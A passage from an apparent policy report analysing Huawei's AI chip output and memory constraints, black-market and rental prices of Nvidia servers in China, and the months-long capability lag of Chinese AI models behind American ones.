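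The embargo may help Huawei most in software. Chinese laboratories that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and they find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make Huawei's CANN software competitive, although it is still years behind and Chinese laboratories continue to choose Nvidia when they can.

### Whether dies or memory are the limit

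In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire made two forecasts of Huawei's production. His median forecast was 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. His second forecast, which he called very aggressive, doubled each number. Even with the higher numbers, Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's would fall from 5 percent in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was making more and better chips.

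The higher forecast for 2025, 805,000 chips from Patel and colleagues, now looks about right, since Epoch AI puts Huawei's production that year at 800,000. Epoch AI's figure for 2026, 1.5 million, is halfway between McGuire's two forecasts. His conclusion holds despite this error, because doubling 2 or 3 percent of Nvidia's output still gives a very small share.

McGuire and SemiAnalysis differ more over what holds Huawei back. McGuire suggests that the 950's lower speed could mean SMIC is struggling to make good AI chips at scale, and that TSMC may have made nearly all of Huawei's best earlier ones. Patel and colleagues think SMIC already has plenty of capacity. They estimate that its most advanced lines could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that a third of that would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies. They calculate that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs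 in 2026 if China had enough HBM for all its dies, but about 300,000 with only Chinese HBM.

Relaxing the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would not help Huawei much if McGuire is right, but it could increase production several times over if Patel and colleagues are. Five million 910Cs would amount to only about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of Nvidia's expected output in 2026. But with that many chips of its own, China would have far less reason to accept a coalition's rules in exchange for chips. The coalition's members would therefore have to control HBM as strictly as finished chips.

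Huawei has already worked around part of the memory shortage. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected its output to fall in 2026 without smuggling and considered slower kinds of memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then built the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory and makes up half of the units Epoch AI expects for 2026.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's main projection assumes that Huawei has only Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as Cambricon and others compete for it. It also assumes that a smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei.

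| Scenario | Huawei's yearly output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | about 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

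Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable memory each company has and the amount of computing power it attaches to each gigabyte:

*2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200*

*2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100*

The memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth of what it was as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory more than triples, so the gap in total computing power only halves. By 2028, a shortage of memory would be becoming less of a problem for Huawei than the weakness of its chips.

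The scenarios with only Chinese HBM are closer to a lower bound than a forecast, because they leave out every chip with slower memory. If Chinese companies supply the memory for the 950PR, as Epoch AI thinks they could, Chinese-made memory of all kinds would support about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. The 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM is also three-quarters lower than it would otherwise be, because Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its planned capacity only at the end of the year and that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months.

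The smuggling scenario, at the other extreme, would require more than $40 billion worth of HBM in a single year, an amount Epoch AI calls implausibly large. The 2030 estimate is a rough calculation that assumes an 18-fold increase in China's HBM wafers after 2026 and a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published.

Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei moved up its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, and admitted that it could not meet demand. If the chip doubles the Ascend 950's speed, as Huawei promises in its roadmap, it will be the company's first to match the arithmetic speed of the H200, the strongest chip Nvidia may lawfully sell to China. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. The new schedule would reduce that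 to about nine times.

Releasing the 960DT earlier would do much less for Huawei's total output. The chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), compared with 96 in the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. The 960DT would be twice as fast but use three times as much memory. As long as memory limits production, each 960DT uses memory that could have gone into three 950DTs, which reduces the total computing power Huawei can sell.

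Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processor dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. It intends to practise on phone chips and use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030. Stacking is much harder with large dies. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1 percent of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies would. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, using a denser process. If the Chinese government hoped to wait out an embargo, it would be relying on a technique that Huawei has yet to prove on a large chip.

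### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI also compared the two companies' chips by price, using about $40,000 for a B300 and an assumed $20,000 for a 950DT. Per dollar, the B300 offered 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 950DT, half its advantage per chip. The two chips offered the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

The assumed price is now out of date. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. At that price, most of the apparent bargain disappears:

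| Chip and price | B300's advantage in 4-bit arithmetic per dollar | B300's advantage in memory bandwidth per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 950DT at $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | 3.4 | none |
| 950DT at $37,300 (Reuters) | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 950PR at $11,900 (Reuters) | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The old 910C still matches the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, even after its price rose to more than 110,000 yuan, or about $16,400. But Cunningham estimates that it needs about three times as much energy per token as the 950DT, which is roughly as energy-efficient as Nvidia's GB300, a system built around the B300.

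Only part of the price increase is due to exclusion. HBM is scarce worldwide, so Nvidia's customers may pay more too. But Reuters' sources said Chinese chipmakers increasingly rely on the grey market, where HBM typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. A state that joined a coalition would avoid that extra cost.

The disadvantage also depends on what the chips are used for. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth of an Ascend 950DT and does the inference work of three to five of them. For training, which needs more arithmetic and constant communication among chips, he estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten.

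Nvidia makes about four chips for each one Huawei makes. If every Huawei chip performed like a 950DT and every Nvidia chip like a GB300, the computing power Nvidia produces each year would be about 12 to 20 times Huawei's for inference and 30 to 40 times for training. The true training gap is probably wider, because half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poorly suited to training. If China lost access to foreign chips, it could therefore replace them much more easily for running its models than for training new ones.

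### Linking weaker chips together

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's equivalent has 72 chips in one rack. Any chip in the CloudMatrix can exchange data with any other at full speed, but that speed is less than half that of Nvidia's Blackwell systems.

On 16-bit arithmetic, the CloudMatrix has about 1.6 times the computing power of a rack of B300s, but it needs more than five times as many chips. At the prices above, its chips alone would cost about $6.3 million, compared with $2.9 million for Nvidia's. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it also used significantly more electricity, and Cunningham's figures imply about 550 kilowatts per system. Electricity may be a smaller obstacle for China than chips are, but a larger system also has more cables and optical parts that can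 fail.

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei's cloud business uses the system to run DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and other Chinese models for customers. These models suit the system well because most of them are divided into many parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute.

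Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, but it cannot give every pair a full-speed link. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the system. Data crossing the system passes through shared connections that may be congested. Software can reduce the problem by assigning work that requires a lot of communication to nearby chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

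Linking chips together also does not increase their supply. McGuire calculates that even on his higher forecast, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger ones by 2027. Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its racks in the same period.

That shortage also limits what Huawei can offer other countries. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that the company planned to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and worldwide on 30 November. A smaller state that stayed outside a coalition might in principle rent from Huawei, but it would compete with Chinese companies for the same chips.

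### Training runs on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have long preferred foreign chips for training. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, appeared in January 2024.

DeepSeek tried and failed to switch to training on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. Chinese officials had encouraged it to use Ascends after the success of its R1 model that January. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, the company could not complete a successful training run for its next model, R2, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and had more success using Ascends for inference.

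By 2026, DeepSeek was relying more on Huawei. In April it released a preview of its V4 model and said it had adapted the model to Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that Ascends had done some of the training. This may not have included pre-training, the long first stage that uses much of the compute, when a model learns from trillions of tokens. Later stages, known as post-training, are often easier for weak chips because much of the work is having the model write answers and scoring them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers adjusted all the stored values of a smaller V4 model on 128 Ascend 910Cs, and the run finished without errors.

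According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder said that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for inference. He estimates that the Huawei chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the full V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion if most of the work went to the smaller version. He puts DeepSeek's demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so the Huawei chips could plausibly handle all of its inference.

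The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can also handle pre-training comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* states that the whole training run used specialised AI chips and never had to return to an earlier saved version. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that the cluster had more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan has not named the chips' maker, but it disclosed that they had less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H800, so Cunningham infers that they were Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar.

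The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the stored values that training adjusts, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per active parameter per token. With 35 trillion tokens of training data, that gives

*6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations*

The run would have needed 33 times as much computation if all the parameters had been active. Cunningham assumes that the chips used 30 percent of their theoretical capacity for useful arithmetic, a figure Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends. Allowing for interruptions, he estimates that the run took about 33 days. Meituan has published neither the run's duration nor its efficiency, so it is unclear how much more the run cost than it would have on Nvidia chips.

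The cluster was also small by American standards. If the chips were 910Bs, 50,000 of them would equal about 19,000 H100s, roughly a fortieth of what Oracle is building for OpenAI at one campus in Texas. In Meituan's own comparison, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming skill. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that newer models have since overtaken, scored 69.2 percent.

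Cunningham also considers a larger run, on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. He estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the final training run in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. The final run may be a fifth or less of all the computing a new model requires, because developers first have to test designs and data. He therefore thinks a laboratory would need 50,000 to 100,000 950-generation chips for much of a year.

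Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DT chips in 2026. That would be enough for three to six such programmes in all of China, if no company used any of them to serve customers.

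## What black-market and rental prices show

Chinese companies that need more computing power than Huawei can supply often turn to smuggled Nvidia chips. The prices they pay give some idea of how much they value these chips. In late 2025, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China. Within a year, sellers were asking more than four times as much, while the American price had risen by only about a tenth.

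### What a premium measures

If smugglers can bring in only a limited number of servers, the price rises until there are only as many willing buyers as servers. The price is then roughly what one more server is worth to the next buyer in line. Part of it covers the cost of smuggling:

*price in China = price abroad + cost of smuggling + sellers' profit from scarcity*

The cost of smuggling includes transport, taxes, bribes, middlemen's fees and a reward for risking prison. Caijing's *倒卖B300* (2026), an article about the trade in B300s, gives figures for two of these. One middleman hoped to earn about $5,000 per server, and ordinary imports to the mainland carry a value-added tax of 13 percent. On a server declared at its American price of $550,000, the two come to less than $80,000. Bribes and legal risk may cost much more, but people outside the trade can only guess how much.

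Nvidia does not repair smuggled servers, so buyers will pay less for them than for the same machines with a warranty. They will also pay less if they fear American sanctions or Chinese prosecution.

*value of a lawful server = price in China + expected cost of breakdowns + buyer's legal risk*

A coalition would offer its members lawful servers with support, so the black-market price understates what each of the first few servers would be worth to China. The price is a much weaker guide to the value of a million more chips, because companies would put the later chips to less valuable uses and the price would fall towards the world level. Multiplying today's premium by the number of chips China lacks would therefore exaggerate the national loss.

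### The price of a B300 server

In April 2026, Reuters reported in an article carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan in China, up from 4 million in late 2025, while the US price had risen from $500,000 to about $550,000. By mid-year, traders told the Financial Times that the Chinese price had passed 8 million yuan, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Caijing heard quotes above 15 million yuan in September and above 17 million yuan on 10 October. News reports gave a price of $2.8 million in early November, and later that month sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, according to Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

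| Date | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of the American price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $0.6 million | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $1.0 million | 1.9 |
| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan | $1.2 million | 2.1 |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | 4.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | 4.6 |
| Early November 2026 | – | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
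| Late November 2026 | – | up to $3.4 million | 6.2 |

The multiples use Reuters' American prices. The Financial Times put the American price of the DGX B300, Nvidia's own eight-chip server, at about $400,000, which would raise the mid-2026 multiple from 2.1 to 2.9. The Chinese figures also mix typical prices with the highest ones. Reuters' figure was at the top of Caijing's April range of 5.5 to 7 million yuan.

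The $2.8 million figure only makes sense for an eight-chip server, and it fits Caijing's October quotes. News reports disagreed about what the money bought. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, called it a "chip markup", and the headline of Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, called it the price of a rack. A single chip costs about $40,000 in the United States, so a $2.8 million chip would be 70 times the normal price. The 72 chips in one of Nvidia's racks would cost about $2.9 million at that price, so a $2.8 million rack would carry no premium. The $3.4 million figure is also for a server. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, credits the journalist Joshua Yang with finding B300 servers for sale in China.

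These are prices for servers that sellers claim to have in stock. Buyers willing to wait could get much lower quotes. According to Caijing, a server for delivery in 8 to 12 weeks cost about 9.06 million yuan in early August. On 8 September, a contract for delivery in 4 to 8 weeks was priced at 10.3 million yuan including tax. That was about 2.8 times the American price, but servers in stock cost over 15 million yuan at the time.

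The lower price partly reflects the risk that the seller won't deliver. Caijing describes a seller who agrees to a price of 7 million yuan and finds, when the server arrives, that others are selling for 13 million. He can pay the buyer a 30 percent penalty of 2.1 million, sell the server to someone else and still make 3.9 million more than by honoring the contract. One middleman believed that all the servers in stock had come from such broken contracts. While prices are rising, the lower quotes may therefore be for servers that buyers never receive.

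Financing documents seen by Bloomberg contain a rare written record of a price, 432 million yuan for 32 B300 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang, or 13.5 million yuan (about $2 million) per server. A Thai account of the Bloomberg report (Bangkokbiznews, 2026) treats the sum as the servers' value, while *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) treats it as the total rent that the AI company Moonshot had agreed to pay.

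Bloomberg calculated that the sum was about 350 percent above the American rate. This implies an American figure of about $450,000 per server, between the Financial Times' purchase price and Reuters', so Bloomberg was probably comparing the sum with purchase prices. The contracts date from 4 August, when 13.5 million yuan was a plausible price for a server in stock. But Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner, which describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. The owner had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

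### Older chips and Huawei's

Premiums on other Nvidia chips also rose. In January 2026, a server with eight H200s cost about $330,000 on the black market, 50 percent more than Nvidia's official price for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. Washington had already agreed to allow H200 sales, but Chinese customs officers were holding the chips at the border, so Beijing was responsible for much of this premium.

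The price of servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Chinese companies could legally buy A100s until October 2022, and many were already in the country. Arresting smugglers did not remove those chips, so the price probably rose because buyers who could not get newer chips were competing for old ones. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, also rose, from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000.

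The old servers were still cheaper for the amount of 8-bit arithmetic they could do. At mid-2026 prices, an A100 server cost about 230,000 yuan per H100-equivalent, compared with 400,000 for a B300 server. Buyers paid more for the B300 partly because it has far more memory and uses less electricity for the same work.

Huawei's prices help explain what buyers wanted the B300 for. Cunningham estimates how many Ascend 950DTs it takes to replace one Nvidia chip. By those estimates, and at Huawei's September price, the Huawei chips needed to match an eight-chip Nvidia server would have cost 6 to 10 million yuan for inference, or 16 to 20 million for training. A B300 server in stock cost about 15 million yuan at the time.

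A company that needed chips only for inference would have saved money by buying from Huawei, if Huawei had any to sell. Some buyers who paid 15 million yuan probably wanted to train models, while others may have been unable to get 950DTs. Nvidia's chief executive has argued that China's plentiful energy would let its companies compensate for less efficient chips by using more of them, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*. The high price of B300s suggests that many buyers could not do this in 2026.

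### Arrests, customs policy and demand

Reuters' sources said prices had been climbing since early 2026 and rose sharply after the United States charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. In August, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people over illegal exports of servers, some of which had gone through Japan.

Beijing's block on H200s also restricted supply, and buyers who might have chosen them turned to B300s and A100s. In September, Nvidia made its first small, tightly controlled H200 deliveries (Fadilpasic, 2026, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*). B300 prices kept rising anyway, so these deliveries were probably too small to relieve the shortage.

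Demand grew quickly over the same period. Morgan Stanley estimated, according to Reuters, that Chinese models' share of the tokens processed worldwide rose from 5 percent in March 2025 to 32 percent a year later. Usage at three big Chinese developers reached six or seven times its December level by February and March. Higher worldwide costs, including for memory, explain little of the increase in the Chinese price up to April, because the American price rose by about $50,000 between late 2025 and April while the Chinese price rose by more than $400,000.

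The quantity of smuggled chips can help separate these causes. A crackdown that raises prices should reduce the number of servers reaching China, while growing demand should increase it. SemiAnalysis' trade figures, discussed earlier, suggest that smugglers brought in more chips in 2026 than in either of the previous two years. If so, demand must have grown faster than enforcement could reduce supply. But the annual totals can't show whether supply fell after particular arrests, so enforcement could still explain a price rise in a single month.

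Speculation probably added to the increase in the autumn. Caijing found former restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners trying to trade B300s. One seller would sell a server in stock only if the buyer also ordered eight for later delivery. Buyers hoping to resell at a profit can push up prices even when demand for AI computing hasn't grown.

### The rule of November 2026

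The United States announced its restrictions on remote access on 16 November 2026, three days before they took effect. This created something close to a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group but not another. If Chinese companies could no longer rent chips abroad, rental demand should have fallen there and risen inside China.

At the end of October, renting one B300 cost $7.72 an hour, according to an index from Liquid Compute, a New York startup. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the rent had fallen 7 percent to $7.19 by 24 November. Meanwhile, the highest asking price for a B300 server in China rose from about $2.8 million to $3.4 million.

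There is also direct evidence of Chinese customers leaving the market abroad. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia after Washington announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Owners then offered thousands of B300s for resale, and two people told CNBC that these had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. One seller told GPU Mart, an online marketplace, that it was selling because of the rule.

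The fall in rents may have begun before the rule, though. Liquid Compute's chief executive said B300 rents had risen steadily from $4.55 a year earlier but were already falling during October. Nvidia may have reduced Chinese demand abroad before Washington acted by telling its cloud partners to get at least 51 percent of their business from customers outside China. News of that quota came out in early November. The arrival of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips could also have made B300s less attractive everywhere.

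It is unclear whether there was a worldwide surplus of B300s. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November. But Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, cites a Taiwanese report that new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Both could be true if data centres that lost Chinese tenants had spare servers while Nvidia's factories were still working through earlier orders. Liquid Compute is building an exchange for computing power, so it benefits from attention to its price index.

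A worldwide surplus or a new generation of chips would normally lower prices in China as well, so neither explains why prices in the two markets diverged. But the evidence for the increase in China is weak. Ferreira puts the late-November prices at five to six times the American level. The lower end of that range is about $2.8 million, the same as the early-November figure, so typical prices may hardly have changed. Prices in China had also been rising for months before the rule.

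Several other events in November could have raised Chinese prices. Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, which smugglers had used as routes to China. On 23 November, the US government put Megaspeed, the Singaporean company accused of smuggling, on its trade blacklist. The rule's effect on data centres may also take longer to appear, because they have 90 days to obtain licences, according to Stan.

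### Why rents were low when servers were expensive

In April, Reuters reported that the rent for a B300 server in China had reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At the exchange rate given by Pan, Mo and Chen, the reporters on that story, and with 730 hours in a month, this comes to

*190,000 ÷ 6.83 ÷ 8 chips ÷ 730 hours ≈ $4.76 per chip-hour*

Liquid Compute's rental index rose from $4.55 in November 2025 to at least $7.72 the following autumn. If it rose at an even pace, the world rent was about $6 in April, and even a high Chinese rental quote was about a fifth lower. This comparison is rough because customers who commit to a full year usually pay less per hour than those who rent for a short time. Buyers in China, meanwhile, were paying almost twice the American price for the same server.

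In 2024, when smuggled chips were plentiful, a server with eight A100s rented for $6 an hour in China and about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. By mid-2026, a Financial Times survey found that rents in China matched or exceeded American ones, though not by as much as purchase prices did.

One likely reason is competition from abroad. Until November 2026, many Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia or Indonesia at world prices, so a data centre in China could not charge much more without losing those customers. Companies that needed the server itself had no such alternative. If this explanation is right, rents in China should rise sharply as the new rule takes effect, and that increase would be better evidence of the value of remote access than asking prices in Shenzhen.

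Expectations can also cause the purchase price to diverge from rent. Rent pays for a server's current use, while the purchase price depends on the server's expected earnings over several years and its possible resale value. A buyer who expected the shortage to worsen might have paid 7 million yuan in April, even though that equaled 37 months of rent. In the United States, a server cost about 16 months of rent at $6 per chip-hour.

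By October, buyers would have had to expect very high rents to justify the price. To recover 17 million yuan in the roughly four years that a chip stays useful for frontier training, an owner would have to charge about $9 per chip-hour and keep every chip rented around the clock, before paying for electricity or interest. At $3.4 million per server, the owner would have to charge about $12, compared with a world market rent of $7.19. Some buyers may have had uses worth that much, but others were probably hoping to resell.

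Fear of sanctions, by contrast, should raise rents relative to purchase prices. Reuters' sources said that many Chinese technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their books, which should increase demand for rentals. That makes the low rents in April harder to explain unless cheap chips abroad, or servers bought before prices rose, were holding them down.

### Asking prices and completed sales

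Most of these prices come from people who want to sell servers, and nobody publishes how many they sell. In August, a middleman interviewed by Caijing went to a Shenzhen hotel where a B300 owner was supposed to be staying, but found only 40 or 50 other middlemen. After two months of searching, he had not completed a deal. Several people may advertise the same server, and an owner may quote a very high price without having a buyer. One Shenzhen vendor said he also sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians, so some of the demand comes from outside China.

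Contracts and loan records are better evidence of what buyers pay, but they seldom identify the chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan between July 2025 and January 2026. That is about 213,000 yuan per chip, less than half the 500,000 yuan implied by the B300 server price of late 2025, but these institutions may have bought cheaper models.

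China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) cites Chinese credit records showing that a Shanghai data centre had 128 eight-chip servers in 2024, valued at up to $450,000 each. Their stated computing power works out at 0.97 petaflops per chip, close to an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. The chip model is not given in the records, and borrowers have a reason to put a high value on servers they use as collateral.

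## How much later an excluded state's models arrive

A laboratory that cannot get enough chips has to release its models later or settle for weaker ones. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. A lack of chips probably explains only part of this lag, and joining a coalition would remove only that part.

### Turning test scores into months

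To calculate the lag, an analyst chooses a score and compares the dates on which each country first had a model that reached it:

*capability lag = date of the first Chinese model at that score − date of the first American one*

Epoch AI's scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests. A statistical model estimates each test's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, so it can compare AI models that took different tests. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

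OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed it with 139.3 in January 2025, four months later. By then OpenAI had released o1, which scored 142.7. An updated R1 fell just short of o1 in May 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it in July, seven months after o1's release. The lag therefore depends on the score an analyst picks and on the date of measurement. It is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one. Epoch AI's figures for the lag since 2023 range from 4 to 14 months.

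The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. The forward-looking gap is less certain because it is a forecast, but it is closer to what a government needs to know when it decides whether to join.

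### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests leading models for the American government. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier. The tests covered hacking, programming, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. As in Epoch AI's index, each model has an ability and each task a difficulty:

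*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

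V4 was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested. Five months before, CAISI had found that the best Chinese model at the time, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, improved only modestly on an earlier DeepSeek model.

Moonshot announced a much larger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. Using early test results, scaling01 calculated an ECI score of 155.5, between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing trend lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months. The 90 percent range for K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. That range equals almost four months of American progress at Epoch AI's rate, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

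*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), says the two government institutes judged K3 to be about six months behind. One set of 41 tasks involved flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. According to TechInformed, K3 ran code of its own choosing on none of these tasks, while the best comparison models did so on 20 on average. The six-month estimate rests on a single benchmark, and the institutes switched off safeguards that the American models have in public use.

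### Test choice, unreleased models and distillation

DeepSeek's own results imply a much shorter lag. On the tests the company chose to report, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found the largest differences on tests that DeepSeek had left out. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train for it, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 scored 44 percent, but V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests.

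CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export rules, which gives it some interest in finding that Chinese models are behind. But it committed to a list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test. Its figure is probably the better guide to general ability.

| Chinese model | Tests used | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Those DeepSeek reported | about 2 |
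| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Those the US government chose | about 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Government hacking tests | about 6 |

The Artificial Analysis Index gives 58 percent of its weight to short programming problems and to tasks in which a model acts as an agent. It may be the more useful measure for a business that wants a programming assistant, but it is less informative about mathematics or science.

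News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. These percentages cannot be converted directly into months, and they shrink when both sides get nearly full marks on easy tests, as V4 and GPT-5.5 did in mathematics.

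Public scores also leave out models that American companies have not yet released. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese developers also test their models before release, so the measured lag is off only by the difference between the American and Chinese delays. Scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing could add a month to the lag.

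Unreleased models matter more for the forward gap. Scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI. If the trend since 2023 continues, a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced (range about 9 to 14 months). Moonshot's own trend was steeper and would reach it in December 2026.

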